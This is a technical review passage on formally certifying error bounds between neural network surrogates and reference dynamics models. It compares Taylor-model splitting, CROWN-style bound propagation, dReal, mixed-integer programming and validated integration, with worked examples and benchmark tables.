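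With a tolerance of 0.06, no valid proof exists. The two halves are also too wide at this tolerance, so the algorithm splits them into quarters. On the box from 0 to 0.25, for x above about 0.178, the surrogate is at least 0.06 above the bottom of the band. If the verifier returns x = 0.19, the real error is 0.0589, so the violation is spurious and the algorithm splits the box again. If it returns x = 0.22, the real error is 0.0616 and the surrogate has failed.

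With several variables, the algorithm must also choose which variable to split the box along. It first finds the variables that appear in a nonlinear term of the output in question. For each of these, it moves a short distance from the centre along that variable's axis and measures how far the tangent departs from f. It then splits the box along the variable with the largest discrepancy. If splitting continues, the algorithm eventually splits along the other variables that enter the surrogate nonlinearly, because smaller boxes can also make Marabou's task easier.

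It treats each output separately, which the maximum norm permits. The jet engine model that Abate and colleagues also used shows the benefit:

dx/dt = −y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.1

dy/dt = 3x − y

The second equation is linear, so its tangent is exact and needs no splitting. The first curves only in the x direction, so only x needs to be split. On the domain from −1 to 1 in both variables, cutting x into 16 slices brings the remainder below the tolerance of 0.012. A grid with the same spacing in both directions would have 256 boxes.

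Each box is an independent problem, so several processors can share the work. If the algorithm fails to certify the whole domain, its record of which boxes passed is still useful. Mathiesen and colleagues note that ε could differ from box to box, giving a tighter bound wherever the surrogate is more accurate.

### How it compares with a general solver

Before this method, Abate and colleagues certified their surrogates with dReal, a solver for general nonlinear formulas. Mathiesen and colleagues tested both approaches on ten systems, using surrogates with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They limited dReal to one hour per system and ran the tests on a machine with a desktop processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

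| System | Variables in the equations | Tolerance ε | Taylor method (seconds) | dReal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 | 458.91 |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.165 | 0.35 | 234.52 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19.27 | over 3,600 |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.04 | 3.92 | over 3,600 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 2.14 | over 3,600 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 11.93 | over 3,600 |
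| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 48.76 | over 3,600 |
| Sine 2D | 2 | 0.02 | 69.06 | over 3,600 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69.47 | over 3,600 |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | not stated | 94.51 | over 3,600 |

The Taylor method certified the full domain for all ten systems, each in under two minutes. dReal finished only the two single-variable systems and took about 820 times as long on the water tank.

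Mathiesen and colleagues also tested much smaller surrogates, with 10 to 28 neurons, for six of the systems. dReal certified all of these within 40 seconds, and it matched the Taylor method's time of a few hundredths of a second on two of them. The Taylor method's advantage is therefore greatest with larger networks, which are worth certifying because they can support tighter bounds. The water tank's tolerance was 0.097 with the small network and 0.007 with the large one. The latter is about a quarter of a percent of the range of the tank's rate of change.

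The spacecraft result is harder to interpret because Mathiesen and colleagues give neither its tolerance nor its domain. The system has five states and two control inputs, far more than the others, but certifying it would be much easier with a loose tolerance and a small domain.

The equations are also simpler than the number of variables suggests. Two of the five outputs are linear, and a third depends on only two variables. Of the other two, one depends on five variables and the other on six. The spacecraft's angle around the Earth does not appear in any of the formulas.

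### Linear bounds through the whole graph

The Taylor method simplifies f and leaves N to an exact verifier. Linear bound propagation simplifies both f and N by replacing each nonlinear operation in the computation graph with a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that bound the operation from below and above on the current box. It then combines these relaxations into linear bounds on the final output.

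The best-known version is CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extended the approach to general computation graphs, so one graph can contain both a dynamics formula and a neural network.

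To find an upper bound on the error in the one-neuron example, the method needs an upper line for the neuron and a lower line for x², since the error formula subtracts x². On the full domain, the neuron's output is never more than 0.5x, and x² is never less than x − 0.25. Substituting these gives

N(x) − f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5x − (x − 0.25) = 0.25.

All the terms in x cancel. Plain interval arithmetic cannot do this because it turns each term into a range before adding.

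The lower bound needs a line below the neuron, and any line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 is valid. With α = 0.5, the error is at least −0.25, which matches the Taylor result. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound falls to −0.5. The α-CROWN version of the method therefore searches for the best slopes.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure, which works backwards from the output, substituting a linear bound for each operation until only the inputs remain. The sign of each coefficient determines whether the upper or the lower bound applies. If a value feeds several operations, as x does here, the procedure adds up the coefficients from all of them, so opposing terms can cancel. The amount of computation is similar to that for a gradient, and the result is sound if each local relaxation is.

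Each relaxation depends on the range of values entering the operation, and the verifier can find that range by running the same procedure on the earlier part of the graph. For a sine curve, the bounding lines are tangents and chords chosen according to which way the curve bends. For a product xy with lower limits a and b on the two variables, the inequality (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0 rearranges to

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab,

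whose right-hand side is linear. The gap between the two sides is zero at the lower corner of the box. At the opposite corner it equals the product of the two widths, so halving both sides of the box cuts it to a quarter.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, combines these bounds with domain splitting. Its bounds on a given box can be looser than the Taylor method's because it approximates the network as well, but it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Splitting helps with the network too. A ReLU neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout a box is exactly linear there and needs no approximation. In the one-neuron example, cutting the domain at 0.5 fixes the neuron on both sides, and linear propagation then gives the exact bound of 0.0625.

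One of the verifier's standard rules for choosing which axis to split works less well for difference networks. It scores each axis by multiplying the box's width along that axis by the size of the variable's coefficient in the linear bound, then splits the axis with the highest score. When a surrogate follows its reference closely, the slopes of N and f largely cancel, so the coefficients are small even where f curves sharply. On the full domain of the one-neuron example, the score is zero, yet a split reduces the bound from 0.25 to 0.0625. Mathiesen and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by measuring the tangent's error directly.

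Researchers also combine the two approaches. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses certified Taylor expansions for the dynamics and linear bound propagation for a network meant to certify safety. *Closing the Loop* (2026) feeds enclosures of nonlinear dynamics into linear bound propagation to verify systems with neural network controllers. Mathiesen and colleagues switch to CROWN for references that lack second derivatives, such as ReLU networks. They also describe a fallback that requires only a Lipschitz constant and the value of f at the centre of the box. It produces a constant band, and in the one-neuron example with a single box it gives an error bound of 1.75, which is looser than the bound from plain intervals.

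### Higher-order Taylor models

A tangent with a band around it is a Taylor model of order one. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box. Neumaier (2002) traces the idea to Lanford's work around 1980 and credits Berz, Makino and Hoefkens with popularising it from 1996. A prominent early application was computing asteroid motion with guaranteed error bounds.

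To add two Taylor models, a verifier adds their polynomials and adds their intervals. Multiplication produces terms of higher order than the model allows, and *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) describes how the verifier bounds these terms and moves the bounds into the interval. The polynomial keeps most of the dependence on x, so shared terms can cancel as they do with linear bounds.

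On small boxes, raising the order of a Taylor model quickly tightens its remainder bound. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) states that the accuracy of an order-n model scales with the (n+1)-st power of the domain size. For sin x on an interval of radius 0.5, the Lagrange formula bounds the remainder by 0.125 at order one and 0.0026 at order three. Halving the interval divides the order-one bound by 4 and the order-three bound by 16.

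The advantage can disappear on large boxes. If the interval extends π to either side of its center, a full cycle of sine, the order-three bound is about 4.06, even though sine stays between −1 and 1. *Polynomial Inclusion Functions* notes that Taylor models perform very well on small domains but require a higher order or further splitting on larger ones.

To bound the error, the verifier must also compare the polynomial with a neural network. A second-order Taylor model of x² is x² itself, with no remainder, but the verifier still has to bound N(x) − x². With one neuron, this means finding the peaks of two parabolas. A network with three layers of 64 neurons can have a very large number of affine pieces, each with its own polynomial problem.

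Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, bounded the gap between a neural network controller and a polynomial fitted to it. Their network was therefore the original rather than the approximation. Computing the bound directly meant solving an optimisation problem far too large for existing solvers, even with tiny networks. They instead approximated the polynomial with linear pieces, bounded the gap between those pieces and the network, and added the error from the linear approximation.

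The polynomial was worth the effort because it preserved the relation between the state and the control input. In one test, a controller with 300 neurons steered a mechanical system with four state variables. When Dutta and colleagues used only the range of the controller's outputs, the computed reachable set became too large to use after two control steps. With a second-order polynomial and an error interval, they could follow the system for 20 steps or more.

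Mathiesen and colleagues use first-order models so that they can run existing network verifiers on each box, although they say higher-order models would need fewer boxes.

### Why the number of boxes can still explode

The remainder of a first-order model shrinks with the square of the box width, so making it 100 times smaller requires boxes 10 times narrower in every direction in which f curves. With d such directions, the number of boxes grows by a factor of 10^d. For d = 4, the same improvement requires about 10,000 times as many boxes with a first-order model, 100 million times as many with plain intervals, and about 100 times as many with third-order Taylor models.

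A better model of f thus makes the growth slower but still exponential. If every direction needed 16 slices, as x does in the jet engine, seven variables would produce 16^7 boxes, or about 268 million. The remainder on each box can also grow with dimension, because the corners of a box are farther from its centre in higher dimensions. With the same limit on second derivatives and the same side lengths, the Lagrange bound is seven times as large in seven dimensions as in one.

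Adaptive splitting avoids much of this computation when the difficult regions are small, because the verifier keeps large boxes wherever they pass. It helps less when f curves everywhere or, as with adaptive sampling, when the surrogate's error is close to the tolerance over most of the domain. In one run, Mathiesen and colleagues compared two neural networks with only three inputs and had to check 3,504,327 boxes.

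The structure of the formula can matter more than the number of variables. Dutta and colleagues wrote their polynomial as a sum of smaller ones. A term of degree two involves at most two variables, so they could divide each small polynomial's domain separately and split the error tolerance among the polynomials. Many physical models have a similar structure, with each equation containing a few interactions between pairs of variables. A verifier can't use this method on a model in which every variable interacts strongly with every other.

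Another option is to split the range of a value inside the computation graph, such as the input to a sine or a product, instead of the state domain. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) do this in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* to tighten the relaxation of that operation alone. Their method estimates which split will improve the final bound most and takes the split point from a precomputed table. It is part of α,β-CROWN and can handle the AC power flow equations. The number of cases can still double with each split, so the method works best when a few operations cause most of the looseness.

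## Finding the worst error with SMT solvers and mixed-integer programs

Taylor methods and linear bound propagation simplify the reference model before comparing it with the network. A more direct approach is to write the model and the network as one set of equations and pass them to a general-purpose solver. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers take a logical formula containing arithmetic and look for values that make it true. Mixed-integer solvers maximise a quantity, such as the error, when some variables must be whole numbers.

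### Searching for a violation with dReal

Abate and colleagues certified their surrogates with an SMT solver called dReal, which accepts polynomials, sines, exponentials and many other functions. An SMT solver looks for a single solution, whereas an error bound is a claim about every state. They therefore negate the bound and search for a state x such that

x is in X and |f(x) − N(x)| > ε.

If no such state exists, ε is a certified error bound.

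The search alternates between pruning and branching, as Zufferey (2016) outlines. Pruning uses the constraints to cut away parts of a box that cannot contain a solution, and branching splits what remains. Take the one-neuron example with ε = 0.07. On the left half of the domain the surrogate is 0.5x, so it is too high by more than ε only if

0.5x − x² > 0.07.

Since x² is never negative, 0.5x must exceed 0.07, so x is above 0.14. Since 0.5x is at most 0.25, x² must be below 0.18, so x is below about 0.42. Repeating both steps on this narrower interval leaves only the states between about 0.18 and 0.38. In the seventh round the lower limit rises above the upper limit, so the left half contains no such state.

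Zufferey points out that a solver needs only one small box containing a solution to confirm that one exists, but may have to rule out exponentially many boxes to prove that none does. Certifying an error bound always requires proving that no solution exists.

### What the two answers mean

The user of dReal chooses a small number δ, and the solver returns either "unsat" or "δ-sat". Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define both answers. "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution, exactly as written. "δ-sat" means only that a slightly weaker formula has one. To weaken a formula, they rewrite each condition as an equation g = 0 and then accept any values for which |g| ≤ δ. For an error bound, the weaker condition is

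|f(x) − N(x)| > ε − δ.

Sometimes the weaker formula has a solution and the original does not. Both answers are then correct, and the solver may return either. With δ = 0.001, the one-neuron example, whose worst error is 0.0625, gives these results:

| Tolerance ε | Original formula | Weakened formula | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | has a solution | has a solution | δ-sat |
| 0.063 | no solution | has a solution | either |
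| 0.07 | no solution | no solution | unsat |

At ε = 0.063, dReal might return "δ-sat" with a state whose error is 0.0622, which is within the tolerance. Evaluating f and N at that state shows that the counterexample is spurious. An "unsat" answer needs no correction for δ, so a spurious counterexample can prevent a valid certificate but cannot create a false one. The solver must return "unsat" whenever the tolerance is at least δ above the true worst error.

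That guarantee assumes the formula contains the whole error as a single expression. If a separate equation defines each neuron, the solver may relax every equation by δ, and the discrepancies can grow from layer to layer. This may produce more spurious counterexamples, but "unsat" is still a proof.

Gao and colleagues accept the weaker answer because the exact problem is undecidable once formulas include the sine function, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. The δ version is decidable on a bounded domain. Their proof uses a covering argument like the one for sampled errors. An algorithm computes a grid so fine that no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between a state and its nearest grid point, then evaluates the formula at every grid point.

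The grid spacing can come from a modulus of continuity instead of a Lipschitz constant. A modulus of continuity gives how close two inputs must be for their outputs to differ by less than a chosen amount. For example, √x has no Lipschitz constant near zero, but its value changes by less than 0.1 whenever x changes by less than 0.01. The theory therefore covers the two non-Lipschitz systems that Abate and colleagues certified, one with a square root and one with a cube root. The problem is decidable, but with exponentials and trigonometric functions it is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

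### Training against counterexamples

When dReal finds a violation, Abate and colleagues use it to improve the network. Their procedure, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, repeats three steps:

1. Train the network by gradient descent on a finite set of samples.
2. Search the whole domain with dReal for a state where the error exceeds ε.
3. If dReal returns a state, add it and some points near it to the samples, then train again. If dReal returns "unsat", stop.

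The user can fix ε in advance and train until the error on every sample is at most ε, or stop training once the average error is low enough and set ε somewhat above the largest error on the samples.

Training minimises the average error, but the certificate concerns the maximum. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, explain that the maximum error is not differentiable and so is hard to minimise by gradient descent. For networks with piecewise constant outputs, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, they used particle swarm optimisation. This method needs no gradient, so it can minimise the largest sample error directly, but it converges more slowly and works less well with large networks. Mathiesen and colleagues kept gradient descent and added the largest error in each batch to the average, with a weight of 0.001.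 They report that this greatly reduced the number of samples needed.

The loop may never end if the network is too small. In the one-neuron example, the smallest possible worst error for a surrogate with two affine pieces is 0.03125, reached by lowering the whole surrogate by that amount. With ε = 0.05, dReal could return the counterexample x = 0.25, and retraining could then succeed. With ε = 0.03, every candidate has a counterexample, so the user must enlarge the network or loosen the tolerance. On the Exponential model, Abate and colleagues certified an error of 0.5 within five minutes in five of ten runs with 10 neurons and in nine of ten with 20.

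Certification took most of the time in their three slowest cases:

| Model | Neurons | Training (seconds) | Certification (seconds) | Whole procedure (seconds) | Certifier's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 26 | 19 | 194 | 215 | 90% |
| Steam governor | 12 | 42 | 177 | 219 | 81% |
| Exponential | 28 | 27 | 278 | 308 | 90% |
| Water tank | 12 | 48 | 0.001 | 49 | under 1% |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 10 | 13 | 0.5 | 19 | 3% |
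| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 22 | 31 | 15 | 59 | 25% |

The total includes the safety check that follows certification. The slow cases are the ones with the largest networks and the steam governor, which has a third state variable. All of these networks are small, and dReal mostly ran out of time on the larger networks that Mathiesen and colleagues certified with Taylor models.

### Comparison with a regular mesh

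An older way to simplify a nonlinear model is to divide the domain into a mesh of equal simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and approximate f on each simplex with the affine function that matches it at the corners. The surrogate in the one-neuron example has this form, with a mesh of two intervals. If f has bounded second derivatives, a formula gives an error bound in terms of the simplex size and the bound on those derivatives.

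Abate and colleagues compared such meshes with their networks. They started from a target error of 0.5 and kept reducing it until the loop failed to certify a network within 300 seconds. The network figures are averages over those of the ten runs that succeeded.

| Model | Mesh regions | Mesh error bound | Network regions | Network error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 8 | 1.33 | 9 | 0.11 |
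| Jet engine | 128 | 0.083 | 61 | 0.058 |
| Steam governor | 24 | 3.58 | 27 | 0.27 |
| Steam governor | 192 | 0.89 | 236 | 0.18 |
| Exponential | 8 | 13.7 | 9 | 0.29 |
| Exponential | 128 | 0.86 | 75 | 0.15 |

With few regions, the networks' bounds are 12 to 47 times smaller than the mesh's. A network's regions can be narrow where f curves sharply and wide elsewhere, while the mesh has the same spacing everywhere. Part of the gap may come from the mesh formula, which can overstate the error wherever f's curvature is below its maximum, whereas dReal checks each network's error directly.

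The networks' advantage over the mesh shrinks as the mesh gets finer. In two dimensions, using four times as many triangles divides the mesh's error bound by four, so a mesh of 512 triangles would bring the bound for the jet engine to about 0.02, compared with 0.040 for the best network in the comparison. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that a fine enough mesh will have the smaller error, but tools for hybrid automata are rarely designed for more than about a hundred modes.

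### Encoding a network with binary variables

An SMT solver gives a yes-or-no answer for one value of ε. Finding the smallest valid bound takes repeated runs, and ten runs narrow an initial range of 0 to 1 to a width of about 0.001. An optimisation solver can instead maximise the error in a single run.

The usual formulation for ReLU networks is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU neuron is not linear, but it is linear once its on-off state is known. Let z be the neuron's input, h = max(0, z) its output, and β a binary variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four constraints describe the neuron exactly:

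h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ Uβ

h ≤ z − L(1 − β)

When β = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. When β = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. In each case the remaining upper limit is loose enough to have no effect. Engineers call L and U big-M bounds.

In the one-neuron example, the neuron's input is x − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The surrogate is therefore N = 0.5x + h, with

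h ≥ 0, h ≥ x − 0.5, h ≤ 0.5β, h ≤ x − 0.5β, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and β equal to 0 or 1.

Setting β = 0 restricts the state x to values up to 0.5 and gives h = 0, while setting β = 1 restricts x to values from 0.5 upwards and gives h = x − 0.5.

The values of L and U affect both soundness and speed. If U were 0.3, no value of h would satisfy the constraints for x above 0.8, so the program would omit those states and could return a false bound. Limits that are too wide are sound but slow the solver. Solvers first let β take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy because no variable has to be a whole number. With the tight limits, this relaxation allows h to be at most 0.5x, the same upper line that linear bound propagation uses. With limits of −10 and 10, it allows h to be as large as 5.25, although the neuron's output never exceeds 0.5.

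### Exact errors for piecewise affine references

If the reference is also piecewise affine, the error is too, and a MILP can find its exact maximum. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) uses this fact for networks that replace predictive controllers. The reference there is the predictive controller rather than a dynamics model, but the error is calculated the same way. The controller's output is a piecewise affine function of the state when the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the constraints are linear.

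The number of pieces can be enormous, so Fabiani and Goulart avoid listing them. They encode the conditions that identify the optimal solution of the controller's optimisation problem, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Consider a toy controller that chooses the number v closest to x without exceeding 0.5, so that its output is the smaller of x and 0.5. Its conditions are

v = x − μ, v + r = 0.5, r ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0, and either r = 0 or μ = 0.

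The slack r is the room left below the limit, and the multiplier μ measures how far the limit holds v below x. For x between 0 and 1, a binary variable σ expresses the choice between r = 0 and μ = 0:

r ≤ 0.5(1 − σ) and μ ≤ 0.5σ.

A real controller needs one such variable for each constraint. The MILP combines these conditions with those for the network and maximises the difference between the two outputs.

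Fabiani and Goulart tested the method on two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three control inputs, each between −1 and 1. For six networks with between 41 and 73 neurons, including outputs, the worst errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.283. The solver, Gurobi, took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on a laptop to solve the MILP. Listing the controller's pieces took longer than solving the MILP in the two smallest cases, which had 2,235 and 9,161 pieces, and did not finish within an hour in the other four. The MILP's solving time depended more on the number of control inputs than on the number of states.

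In all six cases the worst error was below the threshold that Fabiani and Goulart derive for the system to settle near its target. However, they estimated some of the quantities behind the thresholds numerically, including the region over which they computed the error, so the stability conclusion is less rigorous than the MILP itself. The MILP also requires valid limits on the slacks and multipliers. Fabiani and Goulart prove that finite limits exist, but the user must still supply large enough values.

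Fabiani and Goulart (2022) later extended the method to controllers for linear systems with uncertain coefficients in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*. Although one type of controller has a nonlinear constraint, they proved that its output is piecewise affine and encoded it in a MILP. In ten examples with two state variables and one input, the worst errors ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0255. Solving time rose from about 77 seconds when the region of allowed states had six sides to about 161 seconds when it had 30, because the encoding includes a separate optimisation problem for each side.

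The solver also returns the state with the worst error. Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding this state to the training data if the error is too large, much as Abate and colleagues do with counterexamples.

### Quadratic references and other formulas

If f is quadratic, the search for the worst error becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP). For the one-neuron example, the program for the surrogate's largest overestimate is

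maximise 0.5x + h − x²

under the constraints already given. For each value of β, this expression has a single peak, which a solver can find easily. Both peaks are 0.0625 high. The largest underestimate is harder to find in general, because the solver must maximise x² − 0.5x − h, which curves upwards. An expression like this reaches its maximum at a corner of the region, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In this example there are only three corners to check, and the maximum is 0.

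Higher-degree polynomials can also be written in quadratic form by adding variables to the program. With w = x², the cubic term in the jet engine model becomes xw. The constraints are then quadratic as well, which makes the problem harder. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis cite an earlier study of a 39-node power grid in which a program of this type was still unsolved after five hours.

For sines, roots and exponentials, a MILP can use piecewise linear functions that are proved to lie below and above f. The one-neuron example shows how much the choice of these functions matters. To bound N − f from above, the program needs a lower bound on x². Every tangent to x² lies below the curve, so the program can replace x² with a variable y that must lie on or above each tangent. Using the tangents at 0, 0.5 and 1 gives

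y ≥ 0, y ≥ x − 0.25, and y ≥ 2x − 1.

Maximising 0.5x + h − y then gives 0.125, at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. This is a valid bound but twice the true maximum, because the tangents are farthest from the curve at those two states. The tangents at 0.25 and 0.75 are

y ≥ 0.5x − 0.0625 and y ≥ 1.5x − 0.5625.

With these two well-placed tangents, 0.5x + h − y is at most 0.0625 for every x. This bound is exact, so it is tighter than the bound from three poorly placed tangents.

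A solver can find the better positions by refinement. Suppose it starts with the tangents at 0, 0.5 and 1 and returns x = 0.25 with an apparent error of 0.125. Evaluating the functions gives a true error of 0.0625, so the program adds the tangent at 0.25. The next run returns x = 0.75, and adding the tangent there lowers the bound to 0.0625. Mathiesen and colleagues check apparent violations in the same way, but they split the box instead of adding a tangent.

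Bounding the underestimate requires an upper bound on x², which straight segments between points on the curve provide. The segments joining the points at 0, 0.5 and 1 coincide with the surrogate, so N is never below f. Encoding the segments takes a binary variable to select one, whereas the tangents need none. A function that curves upward in some places and downward in others needs binary variables for both bounds, and the number of pieces grows quickly if several variables interact.

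### Stopping the solver early

Solvers often run out of time on large mixed-integer programs, but an unfinished run can still give a certified bound on the error. Solvers use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and tracks two numbers. The lower bound is the largest error found so far at any state. The upper bound is a value that the error cannot exceed in any remaining case. The run is complete when the two bounds meet.

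For the overestimate in the one-neuron example, the solver first lets β take any value between 0 and 1. The output h can then be as large as 0.5x, so the objective can be as large as x − x², whose maximum is 0.25 at x = 0.5. The true error at that state is 0, so the worst overestimate lies between 0 and 0.25. The solver next sets β = 0 and finds an error of 0.0625 at x = 0.25, which raises the lower bound to 0.0625. The upper bound stays at 0.25 until the solver examines the case β = 1, after which both bounds are 0.0625.

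If a user stops the run before the solver examines the case β = 1, the certified upper bound is 0.25. The largest error found so far, 0.0625, happens to be the true maximum, but until the solver examines that case it is only a lower bound, like the result of Bemporad's search. The upper bound is valid at every stage, apart from rounding in the solver's arithmetic, because the remaining cases always include every state that could have a larger error than the largest one found.

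### Worst errors for AC power flow

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis developed a method for cases where the solver's upper bound falls too slowly. Their reference is the AC power flow equations, which give power and current as quadratic functions of the voltages. These equations are algebraic and not a dynamics model, but they are a useful test for larger problems, with 27 to 399 inputs compared with at most seven in the Taylor experiments.

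They trained networks for four standard test grids with 14, 57, 118 and 200 buses (nodes). The networks had a single hidden layer of 25, 50, 75 and 100 ReLUs. Each network learned corrections to a linear approximation of the equations, so it needed fewer neurons.

The method relaxes the MIQP into a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem without whole-number variables. It replaces each product of two inputs with a new variable and keeps only some of the relationships between the product and its factors. With one input x, a new variable X replaces x², and the only constraint linking them is X ≥ x². The method treats products of the binary variables similarly. Every real state still satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the program's maximum is an upper bound on the error.

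The relaxation can be very loose. For the overestimate in the one-neuron example, the solver maximises 0.5x + h − X, which pushes X down to x², so replacing the square with X doesn't change the bound. For the underestimate, it maximises X − 0.5x − h, and X can grow without limit. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis found the same problem in the full program. They tighten the relaxation with Sherali–Adams cuts, which they obtain by multiplying pairs of valid constraints. Multiplying x ≥ 0 by 1 − x ≥ 0 gives x − x² ≥ 0, which becomes X ≤ x in the relaxed program. This single cut reduces the bound on the underestimate from infinity to 0.25.

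The number of possible cuts grows with the square of the number of constraints. One program for the 14-bus grid has 398 linear constraints and therefore 158,404 products. The method, called sequential targeted tightening, adds only the cuts that the current solution violates most, solves the program again and repeats. In one run, adding 32 cuts over four rounds also removed about 2,500 other violations. Because each round only adds valid constraints, the bound never rises and always stays at or above the true worst error, so a user can stop after any round.

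Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis ran ten rounds for each problem, then gave Gurobi 11.0 the same amount of time on the original MIQP. They tested the predicted power at the five most connected buses in each grid. The table shows Gurobi's upper bound divided by theirs, so values above 1 mean their bound was tighter.

| Grid | Active power, mean ratio (range) | Reactive power, mean ratio (range) | Mean time (seconds) |
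|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 10.1 (0.98 to 24.0) | 8.5 (1.5 to 13.2) | 12 |
| 57 buses | 3.7 (0.29 to 8.0) | 2.1 (0.37 to 6.5) | 274 to 325 |
| 118 buses | 2.2 (0.48 to 5.9) | 0.91 (0.4 to 1.8) | 773 to 836 |
| 200 buses | 948.6 (5.4 to 1,880) | 273.0 (1.8 to 617) | 2,297 to 2,560 |

Their relaxation usually gave the tighter bound, and a much tighter one on the largest grid, but Gurobi did slightly better on average for reactive power in the 118-bus grid. Gurobi was also clearly better on some problems with a favourable shape. One was finding the largest overestimate of a squared voltage in the 57-bus grid, where the quadratic part has a single peak, as in the one-neuron example. Gurobi found the exact worst error there almost 100 times faster than the relaxation found a bound within 5% of it.

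The ratios compare two upper bounds and do not show how close either bound is to the true worst error. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis deliberately do not consider the size of the bounds, which depends on how well they trained the networks, so the study does not establish that these surrogates are accurate enough for use.

The program also considers only voltages for which the network predicts power flows within the grid's operating limits, so the bounds cover only those voltages. That is enough for an optimiser that uses the network to enforce the limits, because it will never choose any others. An engineer who wanted a bound over every voltage that the true equations allow would need a different program, since the network might wrongly place some of those voltages outside the limits.

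Numerical problems were the main obstacle to running the method. The networks' weights differ by orders of magnitude, and multiplying constraints makes the differences larger. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis had to loosen the solver's tolerances to one part in a million, and it still had trouble converging in several tests. The largest matrix in their programs had 599 rows and columns, and they expect the approach to be impractical for significantly larger ones.

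## Reference models that are not explicit formulas

Most of the methods so far use a formula for f, but a formula isn't necessary. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that their algorithm needs only a linear relaxation of f on each box, from any source. More generally, a verifier needs a procedure that takes a box of states and returns a set guaranteed to contain every value of f on that box. Even accurate evaluations of f at single states don't provide this guarantee. Whether such a procedure exists depends on how the reference model is specified.

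### Step maps defined by a differential equation

Many step maps have no explicit formula. Instead, an engineer knows the vector field F in dx/dt = F(x) and defines f(x) as the solution at time h, starting from x. This exact map is called the flow.

A few equations have a flow that one can write down. For their Koopman test, Mathiesen and colleagues trained the network on numerically integrated trajectories but verified it against the exact flow, which they derived from the equations

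dx₁/dt = −0.05x₁

dx₂/dt = −(x₂ − x₁²).

Most nonlinear equations have no such solution, so engineers use a numerical integrator, whose output approximates the flow. Heun's method, for example, computes the slope at the starting state, follows it to a provisional end state, and computes the slope there. It then steps from the starting state using the average of the two slopes.

For the equation dx/dt = −x, with starting states x between 0 and 1 and a step of one unit of time, the exact flow is e⁻¹x, or about 0.368x. Heun's method averages the starting slope, −x, with the slope at the provisional end state, which is 0 because that state is 0. The average is −0.5x, so the method returns 0.5x. A surrogate N(x) = 0.5x matches this output exactly, and a verifier that used Heun's method as the reference would correctly certify an error of zero. But the surrogate differs from the exact flow by up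 to 0.132, at x = 1.

If H is the integrator's output and φ is the flow, then

|N(x) − φ(x)| ≤ |N(x) − H(x)| + |H(x) − φ(x)|.

A certificate against the integrator bounds only the first term on the right. To bound the error against the flow, the verifier must also prove a bound on the second term and add it. For this equation, one Heun step of length h has an error of at most h³x/6, which gives 0.167 for a single step of length 1. With ten steps of length 0.1, the total error is at most 0.0017, because the equation doesn't amplify earlier errors. Integration software often estimates its own error to choose a step size, but the estimate can be too low.

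Bemporad computed the pendulum's next states with Heun's method, so even a fully proved version of that error box would only bound the distance to Heun's output. An engineer may decide that this is enough and declare the integrator to be the reference model. The certificate should then name the integrator and its step size, since changing either changes f. A fixed number of integrator steps is a long formula, so the methods for formulas apply. For example, Mathiesen and colleagues illustrate CROWN on a formula that has the form of one Euler step for an oscillator with a cubic term.

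### Enclosing the exact flow

Validated integration computes a set that provably contains the exact solution. A common approach has two stages. In the example, the integration starts at x = 1 and takes a step of length 0.1.

1. Guess a range that the solution will not leave during the step, such as 0.9 to 1. Within that range the rate of change lies between −1 and −0.9, so the state falls by at most 0.1 during the step. It therefore stays in the range, which confirms the guess.
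2. Apply Taylor's theorem. The second derivative of the solution is x itself, so the state after the step is 1 − 0.1 + 0.005x(s) for some unknown time s during the step. Since x(s) lies between 0.9 and 1, the new state lies between 0.9045 and 0.905.

The exact value is 0.90484. Heun's method gives 0.905, the upper end of the range.

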